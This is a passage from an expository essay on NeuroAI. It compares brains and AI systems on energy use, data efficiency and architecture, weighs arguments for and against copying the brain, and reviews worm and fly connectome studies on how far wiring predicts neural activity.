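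The programme would begin with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Zador and colleagues expect the step from animal to human intelligence to be fairly small, because abstract thought is recent and rests on skills of perception and movement that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. But language models learned to write essays and programs before any machine could live like a mouse. Zador and colleagues could reply that the language models of 2022 still reasoned poorly about physical cause and effect. The models' success since then, though, makes it less likely that a machine needs an animal's skills of perception and movement before it can do useful abstract work.

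Byrnes thinks the main principles of human intelligence will be far easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons, so he would not start with the worm. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be a side effect, or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations, and a researcher would struggle to tell which. Human intelligence gives a builder a clearer target, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. Byrnes also expects to find something different from Zador and colleagues, who stress how much animals can do at birth. He attributes nearly all of those abilities to the brainstem and looks to the cortex for an algorithm that begins with no skills.

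### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.2 megawatt-hours from birth to age 18. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, more than 300 times as much. Later models took far more. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. If each chip drew its full 700 watts, the chips alone used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, roughly 6,800 times what a brain uses by age 18, not counting cooling or other equipment.

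These figures overstate the brain's advantage, partly because a company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies, while every person has to learn to read separately. The brain's figure also leaves out the body that feeds it and the evolution that produced it. Power use during operation is harder to compare. A typical server for a large language model has eight chips that together draw up to 5,600 watts, or 280 times as much as a brain, but it answers many users at once.

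Zador and colleagues attribute part of the brain's advantage to its spikes. A neuron uses far more energy when it spikes than when it is silent, and a typical neuron in the cortex may fire less than once a second, so most of the network is quiet most of the time. Brains also work with unreliable parts. At some synapses, only one spike in ten passes on a signal. An engineer who understood how a brain computes well with such parts might be able to build hardware that uses much less energy.

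A machine could be useful without matching the brain's efficiency, though. Byrnes calculates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. That would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. His figure doesn't include the price of the chips. Efficiency matters more in a robot that carries its own battery.

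### Learning from less data

People also learn language from far fewer words than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will take in about 200 million by adulthood. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a reply to Byrnes and others, lists openly released models trained on 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token counts as a word, these models were trained on 75,000 to 200,000 times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood.

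A child also sees and touches things. The same reply estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, roughly 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. Patel and Byrnes both answer that blind people are as intelligent as everyone else, and Byrnes adds that deafblind people are too. He thinks sight and hearing supply over 99.5% of our sensory data, though he hadn't checked the figure and calls the method of counting controversial. If he is right, the other senses would give a deafblind child about 1.2 × 10^13 bits by age 12, less than a tenth of the text collection. But *Dissolving* gives a rough guess that the other senses, including hearing, together carry about as much as sight. If so, a deafblind child might still receive more data than the model.

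People also bring a great deal of knowledge to each new task. *Dissolving* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which players finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the game's objects beyond recognition, players took over twenty minutes. A network that starts with random weights can't recognise the objects in either version. Likewise, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent more than 15 years learning to see and move. Byrnes accepts this, but says that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

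The brain's size could account for some of its advantage, because larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured this in 2022 and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a company divides its computing budget between N and D in the best way, the term A/N^α comes out at about 0.82 times the term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no A/N^α term at all. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the error, and the model would need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel, who rounds this to ten, concludes that size can't explain a gap of many thousands. The formula comes from ordinary language models and may not hold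 at such extremes, but if it does, people must be learning in a different way.

Engineers have narrowed the data gap in some small worlds, such as video games. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games but did very badly on some of the others. *Dissolving* argues that methods like this save data by using more computing on each example, and estimates that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer chip can provide. Byrnes would count imagined practice as experience too, which would make such programs look less efficient. Either way, EfficientZero's designers got their result by improving an earlier game-playing program. The data gap suggests that better learning algorithms exist, but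 engineers might find them without studying the brain.

### What engineers have already borrowed

Supporters of NeuroAI can point to several methods that AI shares with the brain, although in some cases the engineers got there first.

Convolutional networks borrow loosely from biology. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network based on Hubel and Wiesel's findings in cats, and in 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar one with backpropagation. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in an image, so a detector that learns to find an edge in one corner can find it anywhere. The visual cortex can't copy synapse strengths from one place to another and needs separate neurons for each part of the scene. In MIT School of Science's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), the neuroscientist James DiCarlo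 credits the breakthrough in machine vision to a combination of neuroscience and engineering, and says it had to wait until 2012, when computers were fast enough to train such networks on millions of images.

Temporal-difference learning has a more mixed history. It is a method for learning to predict rewards, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' models of how animals learn. After each step, the program calculates an error:

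δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total reward the program expects from a given situation, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ is positive when it arrives. With practice, the program learns to expect juice after the light, and the positive error moves to when the light comes on. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ turns negative. Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, and he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match in a 1997 paper. Animal behaviour had helped inspire the method, but the link to dopamine came later, when AI gave neuroscientists a theory of what those neurons were doing.

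Experience replay began as an engineering method, which Long-Ji Lin described in 1992. A program stores its past experiences and trains on them again in random order, which makes learning steadier and lets the program learn more from each experience. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the rat hippocampus, a region needed for memory, tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the animal explored. DeepMind used replay in its Atari-playing programs of the 2010s and noted the parallel with the hippocampus. The similarity may mean that brains and machines face the same problem, but Lin's method didn't depend on the rat finding.

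Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's hardware more directly. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, began the field in the 1980s with circuits that imitated neurons. Many later designs send signals only when a model neuron spikes, and keep memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses while drawing at most 2,600 watts. Enough of these machines to hold 86 billion neurons would draw about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much as a brain uses, and enough to hold 10^14 synapses would draw about two megawatts, or 100,000 times as much.

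Zador and colleagues report that some spiking hardware is far faster and more efficient than ordinary chips, but the leading language models still run on graphics chips. Byrnes sees no sign that neuromorphic hardware will matter for human-level AI, and suspects that evolution used spikes only because it had nothing better. A reader of his 2020 essay replied that such hardware would eventually be necessary for robots with brain-sized computers. Both could be right, because the first human-level machine could fill a server room, while a robot would need a much smaller computer.

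### Telling principles from details

The main objection is that nobody can tell which features of the brain to copy without already understanding it. Zador and colleagues call this the "greatest challenge" for their programme. A model neuron that ignores the chemistry of its synapses might omit irrelevant detail or part of the learning rule, depending on how biological synapses learn. Supporters often mention the transistor, which engineers can treat as a simple switch even though a full physical model of one has 22 parameters. But engineers designed transistors to be switches, and nobody has a comparable specification for a neuron.

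Byrnes replies that a builder doesn't need a full list of what matters. Researchers can start with what they know about useful algorithms, the brain and behaviour, and look for a design that fits all of these. If it learns and reasons, whatever they left out wasn't essential. They would add features to a simple model until it worked, rather than remove them from a complete copy as in the detail-first strategy. The experiments take far fewer resources, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model could be missing one feature or twenty.

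*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's internal activity with a brain's, as well as its behaviour. A model would pass if it differed from a brain no more than individual brains differ from one another. Researchers could then see where a model that behaves correctly works differently from a brain. That would help them understand the brain, but an engineer would still have to find out whether removing the difference made the machine any better. Convolutional networks, for example, recognise objects very well but would fail a strict version of this test.

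The history of convolution suggests that trial and error can work, but slowly. Hubel and Wiesel published their main findings on the cat's visual cortex in 1959 and 1962, but nobody could have known from their recordings alone that the layers would be useful in machines and the spikes would not. Engineers found out by building networks without spikes, and took half a century to make those networks good enough to transform machine vision. They now have much faster computers and far more data about the brain. Even so, for Byrnes's forecast to be right, they must find the right features of the whole cortex in half that time or less.

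## The case against copying the brain

Some engineers argue that copying the brain is a waste of effort because machines can become intelligent without resembling one. Some neuroscientists argue that a digital copy would leave out something essential, because a brain's abilities depend on living tissue and its chemistry. Some of these neuroscientists are mainly concerned with whether machines could be conscious, which is separate from whether they could reason, plan and learn.

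### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the engineers' side comes from Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers improve a program by building in their own knowledge of a problem, but progress then stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes the program.

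In chess, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by search, working through the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some 20 years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

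Sutton explains this by the falling price of computing. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power gets the quickest improvement by adding knowledge. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much computing after 20 years, and a method that can use all of it will do better. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of more computing. He wants engineers to build in only the means of discovery and let the machine learn about space, objects and other agents for itself.

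Sutton generalises from four fields that he chose, and two of them are games with exact rules. A program can play Go against itself millions of times, but it can't run a company a million times to see what works. The methods that lost were also based on how researchers thought their own minds worked, which is a different sort of knowledge from a learning rule discovered by recording from neurons. Sutton notes that modern networks for machine vision, his fourth example, still use convolution, which engineers borrowed from the visual cortex. So although the bitter lesson is a good reason not to write a mind's contents by hand, it gives only weak support for ignoring how brains learn.

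In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton doubts whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He looks to animals for examples of such learning. "Squirrels don't go to school," he says, yet they learn all about their world, and he thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. When Patel suggests that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, Sutton replies that people could always have started with human knowledge and added a scalable method later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly.

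### Birds and aeroplanes

People who think copying is unnecessary often point out that aeroplanes fly without looking much like birds. *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (Robitzski, 2017) describes how the French engineer Clément Ader modelled his steam-powered flying machines on bats. They had large bat wings and were almost impossible to control. The Wright brothers succeeded with fixed wings and propellers, but they still learned from birds. They had watched birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and made their own wings twist in a similar way.

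Aeroplane designers can ignore feathers because they know what a wing has to do. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The same formula works for a gliding pigeon and an airliner. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift, so a fast machine can manage with much less wing for its weight, and feathers affect lift only by changing S or C. Nobody has a formula like this for intelligence. An AI engineer who leaves out spikes or neuromodulators therefore can't calculate the effect in advance, and has to build the machine and see.

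An aeroplane also can't do everything a bird can. A pigeon can land on a branch, find its own food and heal after an injury. Airlines don't need these abilities because their passengers only want to get somewhere quickly. The comparison shows that a machine can do one of an animal's jobs, even better than the animal does, without being built like it. It gives no reason to expect that the machine will do the others. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) also makes this comparison but still concludes that learning principles from biology is probably the fastest way to understand intelligence.

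Yann LeCun took a similar position in 2017, when he was director of AI research at Facebook. According to Robitzski, he told an audience in New York that engineers should take inspiration from biology without just copying it, because "retracing evolution will be very difficult from an engineering point of view." Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and the brains it produced also assemble themselves in the womb and repair themselves throughout life. A machine that people build and maintain needs neither ability. This is a sound objection to copying every detail, but it doesn't rule out borrowing design rules, and LeCun later put his name to the NeuroAI programme. He also said in 2017 that "we train neural nets in really stupid ways," quite unlike how people and animals learn.

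### What transformers do without

Language models are now the main evidence that a machine doesn't need a brain's architecture. The transformer inside them turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and tags it with its position in the text. From each list it calculates others, including a query and a key. It multiplies each word's query by the keys of the words before it, and the scores determine how much each earlier word affects the later one. If the query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A key of (−1, 0) gives a score of −1, so that word has much less influence. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words, and each layer of the network scores them all.

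An ordinary artificial unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights. A transformer also multiplies one set of activities by another, which The Transmitter calls an awkward operation to carry out with neurons. Transformers lack the recurrent connections that carry activity from one moment to the next in a brain. A brain holds recent events in that activity and in short-lived changes to its synapses, while a language model adds each word it writes to its input and processes the longer text. These operations are easy on a digital computer, so an engineer who allowed only what neurons can do would give up useful tools.

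In 2025 systems of this kind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Patel raised with Sutton. Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is rather similar inside to a language model. Quanta Magazine reports that such programs can now predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy, which scientists had been unable to do for decades. Language models have improved a good deal since 2025. It is no longer plausible that a machine needs anything like a cortex to do difficult intellectual work.

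The models do owe something to brains. They store what they learn in the strengths of connections, an idea from neuroscience, and they learned from text that people wrote. Sutton emphasized this reliance on human text, arguing to Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but, unlike a person, cannot predict what will happen. He thinks mathematics is a special case because a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning about the physical world. If he is right, the Olympiad result is poor evidence about whether the same design could run a laboratory or look after a child.

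AI models do seem to have lost some abilities by being unlike brains. According to The Transmitter, ChatGPT couldn't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a separate program. Engineers can fix that by giving the model a clock, but the lack of continual learning is harder to make up for. Most deployed models' weights stay fixed after training, so they can use what is in their current text but don't keep learning from experience as every mammal does. LeCun has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. His doubts are consistent with his advice not to copy the brain, because a design can be unlike a brain and still be the wrong one.

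### The logic-gate neuron

Matthew Cobb criticizes the model neuron of McCulloch and Pitts, which adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs worth 1 each and a threshold of 2, it fires only if both are on, which makes it a logical AND. If the threshold drops to 1, either input is enough, and it becomes an OR. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all." The output of the maggot's stretch neuron, for instance, is more like a measurement than a yes or no.

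Cobb is right that maggot neurons aren't on-or-off devices, but most modern artificial units aren't either. A unit can represent a slight stretch as 0.2 and a severe one as 0.9. Seth, who criticizes the idea that brains are computers, describes a mathematical result showing that networks of simple units can carry out any algorithm if they have a memory like the tape in a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. Artificial units can therefore be useful for computing even if they describe neurons poorly.

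Neuromodulators are harder to copy. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network." But *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* lists modulation by diffusion among the things artificial networks can already do. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved robot controllers called GasNets, whose units released an imaginary gas. The gas spread through a simulated space and changed how nearby units responded, even those not connected to the unit that released it.

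Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, thinks equations can stand in for the molecules. In preliminary work from 2024, his team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The result supports Cobb's view that the usual artificial neurons are too simple. It also suggests that a better model could fix this and still run on a digital computer.

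Cobb also makes the broader claim that a maggot "knows things about the outside world in a way that no computer does" because it learns by interacting with its surroundings. A program trained only on text lacks that kind of experience, but engineers can put a program into a robot. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) see no barrier in principle to giving AI systems bodies.

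### Computation in living tissue

*A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026) gives Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's own summary of how they think brains differ from digital computers. They describe biological computation as hybrid, because sudden events such as spikes depend on continuously varying voltages and chemical concentrations, and change them in turn. It is also "scale-inseparable". Engineers can replace a computer's chip without changing the program, but Milinkovic and Aru argue that changing an ion channel or a dendrite in a brain changes the computation itself. Finally, it is metabolically grounded, because a shortage of energy shapes what a brain can represent and how it learns.

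If Milinkovic and Aru are right that brains lack scale separation, this is a serious problem for copying the brain in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that whole brain emulation isn't feasible without it. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the coupling in brains is so dense that changing activity at one scale alters the entire computation.

How much this claim shows depends on what "alters" means. Coffee changes the chemistry of synapses all over the brain, but the drinker still speaks the same language and recognises the same friends. People also think well enough with unreliable synapses. Small-scale events clearly affect the larger scales, but many of a brain's abilities survive considerable small-scale disturbance. Anyone emulating a brain would need to know how much disturbance each ability can survive, and the general claim about coupling doesn't provide that.

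Milinkovic and Aru say less about intelligence. They accept that digital systems can become more capable, and they think materials other than living tissue could support biological-style computation. They worry that consciousness, or "mind-like cognition", might need this kind of computation. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't yet fully established why consciousness should require the features of such computation, which might just be how biology happens to produce it. The same objection applies to intelligence. People need ion channels to add whole numbers, but, as Klatzmann and Doerig point out, a calculator adds them without any.

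In *The Brain, In Theory*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain isn't a "biological computer", because engineers build things to a plan and evolution has no plans or goals. He also disputes the idea that brains are programmable, asking in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* who or what would be changing the synapses to suit some goal. In an artificial network, an engineer chooses the goal and a training algorithm changes the weights. Brette may well be right that the programmable computer is a misleading picture of an animal, but it can still be a workable way to build a machine.

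### Looking for something a computer can't do

To show that intelligence depends on living tissue, someone would have to name a function that intelligence needs and that a digital model can't reproduce. Seth comes close to naming one. He argues that no silicon part could perfectly replace a neuron, because some neurons fire to deal with the waste products of their own metabolism, and silicon would need a metabolism to do the same.

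In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023) propose that neurons may spike to regulate their own energy production. Seth describes this as a finding, but they present it as a theory. In their account, a neuron that receives few signals uses little ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy. The chemical machinery that makes ATP then stalls, and electrons escape and form toxic compounds. A spike uses some ATP and restarts the machinery. Scientists have seen this kind of toxic build-up in other cells, but Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledge that nobody had observed it in neurons.

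They worked the theory out in five increasingly detailed models. One of them has the cell calculate a warning signal,

M = R × (A − A₀)

where R is the level of toxic compounds, A is the level of ATP, and A₀ is a reference level between too little energy use and too much. If M rises above an upper threshold, the cell fires even without input. If it falls below a lower one, the cell stays silent even when other neurons are urging it to fire. In a larger model, spikes of this kind helped to shape the activity of a whole network, so they may matter for behaviour.

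The models undercut Seth's use of the theory, because they are equations that a digital computer can solve. A silicon neuron wouldn't have to prevent toxic waste, since it wouldn't produce any. If the rest of the brain relied on the extra spikes, the chip could keep track of M and send them at the right moments. A chip in a living brain would also have to exchange chemicals with its neighbours, which would be very hard to engineer, but a machine with no living parts wouldn't face that problem.

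Continuous quantities may also be hard to copy, because a computer stores numbers to a limited precision, and in a chaotic system tiny errors grow until they dominate. Suppose a model of a brain starts with an error of one part in 10^16, about the precision of ordinary scientific computing, and the error doubles every ten milliseconds. After 53 doublings, or roughly half a second, the model and the brain could be doing quite different things. Klatzmann and Doerig, writing about consciousness, reply that weather forecasts go wrong for the same reason, but a computer model still captures how hurricanes form, how fast they move and how large they grow. Brains are also full of random noise far larger than a computer's rounding errors. A brain put back into its state of a minute ago wouldn't do exactly the same thing again, so intelligence can't depend on following one exact path.

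Seth grants that computers can simulate continuous and random processes, but he objects that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. This objection may be decisive for consciousness, but it doesn't apply to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means. A simulated chess player really wins games. A simulated brain connected to a robot could really assemble furniture, because the brain's part in that task is to send the right signals to the muscles or motors.

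Seth's example of a steam engine's governor is similar. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine down again. Seth follows the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder in saying that the governor doesn't compute anything, and that replacing it with a computer would be hopelessly inefficient. But power stations now use digital governors on their turbines, so a computer can do the job of a mechanism that doesn't compute.

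None of these arguments identifies a part of intelligence that a digital machine can't reproduce. Klatzmann and Doerig deliberately leave open whether biology has any such unique abilities, and they note that nobody has shown the important features of dendrites to be impossible to build artificially. The case for living tissue is stronger on efficiency. Milinkovic and Aru regard the tight coupling between scales as a way of saving energy, and Seth argues that keeping software separate from hardware uses a great deal of power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed "mortal computation", in which a program is so closely fitted to one piece of hardware that it is lost when the hardware fails. Such a machine might use far less electricity, but its owners couldn't simply copy its weights onto a second machine and would have to teach that machine instead.

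## Whether a wiring diagram determines what a brain does

Anyone copying a brain in detail has to fill in values that a connectome doesn't give, such as synapse strengths. If the wiring allows only a narrow range of workable values, a good map provides most of what an emulation needs. If the range is wide, researchers could map a human brain and still not know what it would do. Researchers can test this in small animals by comparing the whole map with what the living animal's neurons do.

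### Forty years with the worm's map

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each of them in every animal. In 1986, a Cambridge team including John White and Sydney Brenner published a map of its nervous system that was missing part of the nerve cord along the belly. By 2025 there were about ten maps, covering both sexes and five stages of development, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The connections are much the same from one worm to the next. But *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* argued in 2011 that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough. Nobody has yet built a model that does everything a worm does.

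That record proves little by itself. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and for most of those forty years nobody could watch a large part of the worm's nervous system at once. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran a much better test, described in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active, with coloured tags to tell the cells apart. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light, lasting half a second or less, at one neuron and filmed the others. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

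Only 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Neurons with a direct connection responded to each other more often than neurons further apart in the wiring, so the wiring diagram contains information about where signals go. But in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably produced no response in the other.

A signal can take many routes through a network, and some routes may cancel others out, so Randi and colleagues simulated the network to see what the whole map predicts. They based connection strengths on synapse counts, used gene activity to guess which connections excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but over all pairs the predictions were less accurate than giving every pair the average response (R² was below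 zero). The researchers then fitted the connections' strengths and signs (excite or inhibit) to the measured responses, allowing any values but adding no connections that the map lacks. The match improved but stayed poor. Unless the simulation's equations were at fault, wrong guesses about strength can't account for all of the disagreement.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

Some of the worm's signals don't use synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that blocks most of this release. The mutants had fewer working connections than normal worms, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses somewhat better, but still poorly.

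A neuron called RID shows the difference. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. All three have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four maps.

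A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Their signals travelled about as fast as those of other pairs, and some peptide-dependent responses appeared in less than a second. A modeller therefore can't treat all neuropeptides as a slow background influence that can be added after the fast signalling works. Peptides can even reverse the effect one neuron has on another. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY through a synapse, but the peptides it releases make its overall effect excitatory.

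The experiment had weaknesses, which Randi and colleagues acknowledge. The worms couldn't move, and even when they were free, the added genes slowed them to an average of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Their signals may not be entirely normal. Signalling by drifting peptides may also work better in a tiny animal than in a large one, because diffusion over long distances is slow. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, and the measured responses predicted spontaneous activity in other worms better than any prediction based on anatomy.

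Modelling the worm is still possible. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped its peptide signalling separately in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, so a modeller could use that map alongside the wiring diagram. Modelling fewer neurons also helps. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only a core set of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, as an earlier study also found, and their responses to stimulation partly match the measured ones.

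### Many settings, one rhythm

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder examined how much the values missing from a map can vary. They built a three-cell model of part of the circuit Byrnes used as an example, which makes stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters contract in a regular order. Then they simulated about 20 million versions with the same wiring but different synapse strengths and mixtures of ion channels. Many versions with very different values produced nearly the same rhythm.

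Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. A circuit of two neurons is enough to show how it works. Suppose A excites B, and B's firing rate is

r_B = w r_A − θ

where w is the strength of the connection and θ is a threshold that B has to overcome. If the result is negative, B stays silent. A map shows the connection but gives neither w nor θ. Now suppose A fires 20 times a second and a researcher sees B fire 10 times a second. This fits w = 1 and θ = 10, because 20 − 10 = 10. It also fits w = 2 and θ = 30, because 40 − 30 = 10, and it fits every other pair of values for which θ = 20w − 10.

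The two versions of B behave alike only when A fires at 20. When A fires at 30, the version with w = 1 fires 20 times a second, while the version with w = 2 fires 30 times. If w is 1 but θ is 20, B doesn't fire at all when A fires at 20, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour. Different values of w and θ can also produce the same response to one input, but here measuring B's response to a second input would be enough to find both values, because two equations are enough to find two unknowns.

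Degeneracy also appears in larger models of mammalian brains. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 workable versions of a model of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories apart. Four of them had much the same activity and separated patterns about equally well, but their connection strengths varied greatly. In one of the four, the mossy cells, a class of excitatory neuron, never fired because their input was too weak.

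The 2026 work *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* shows how someone who judged models by firing rates alone could easily accept the wrong wiring rule. Its model of the visual cortex normally keeps synapse strengths within the distributions that physiologists have measured. Ten versions without this restriction reproduced recorded firing rates almost as well, with a similarity score of 0.70 compared with 0.73, but their wiring rules were different. In the restricted models, certain excitatory cells had stronger connections if they preferred the same direction of movement. Without the restriction, the stronger connections joined cells that preferred different orientations.

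An engineer who, like Byrnes, only wants a rhythm can use any version that produces one. But someone copying a particular animal needs the version that animal uses, because others may behave differently in the heat, under a drug or after learning.

### Inside the cell and around it

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how much a point neuron leaves out in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the cortex, fed it many patterns of input and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a single hidden layer was enough.

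NMDA receptors pass much more current when the membrane around them is already active, so inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell. Electron microscopy doesn't show how many of these receptors a synapse has, so two cells could look the same in a connectome but respond differently.

The number of layers is easy to misread, though, because the networks were imitating another computer model, which may be more or less complicated than a living cell. Their simple units are also poorly suited to imitating a branching membrane, so they can need many layers to copy a fairly simple process. These networks needed five to eight layers, but better-chosen equations might need far less computation. The figure also comes from large cells. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict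 neural activity across the fly visual system*, treated nearly every neuron as a single point because many neurons in the fly's optic lobe are so small that this works well. They modelled CT1, a giant cell that spans the whole lobe, as many separate compartments. So a simple neuron model that works in a fly may fail in a human cortex.

Other gaps lie outside the individual cell. Neuromodulators in effect select one of several possible circuits from the same wiring, and Randi and colleagues cite the crab's stomach circuit as an example. They also point out that some neurons, such as the starburst amacrine cells of the retina, release both an excitatory transmitter (acetylcholine) and an inhibitory one (GABA). For such cells, a modeller couldn't tell whether a connection excites or inhibits even if every transmitter were correctly labelled.

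Gap junctions are channels that carry electric current directly between two cells. The worm's map includes them, but the main maps of the fly brain do not. A list of neurons and synapses also leaves out glia. These cells remove transmitters and regulate the fluid around neurons, which affects how easily the neurons fire. Models of the fly give some idea of how much a copy can do without these features.

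### What fly wiring has predicted

Shiu and colleagues' 2024 fly model is very simple for its size. Every neuron follows the same equation with the same settings. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter the sending neuron probably uses. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that start feeding, including ones that control the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. They confirmed some of the model's predictions by using light to activate the corresponding neurons in living flies. The model also correctly identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae.

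This is an impressive result for a model with no gap junctions, no neuromodulation and identical cells. But feeding and grooming begin with a clear stimulus and follow strong pathways to the muscles, and the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them. The worm experiment tested every pair of neurons it could, including many with weak or indirect connections. This difference may be why wiring seems to predict so much in the fly and so little in the worm, though the two studies also used different measurements and standards of success.

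Lappalainen and colleagues studied how flies see movement. They combined several partial maps into a regular pattern of 721 columns, giving a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown values: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each kind of connection. Without the map, they would have had to estimate more than a million connection strengths.

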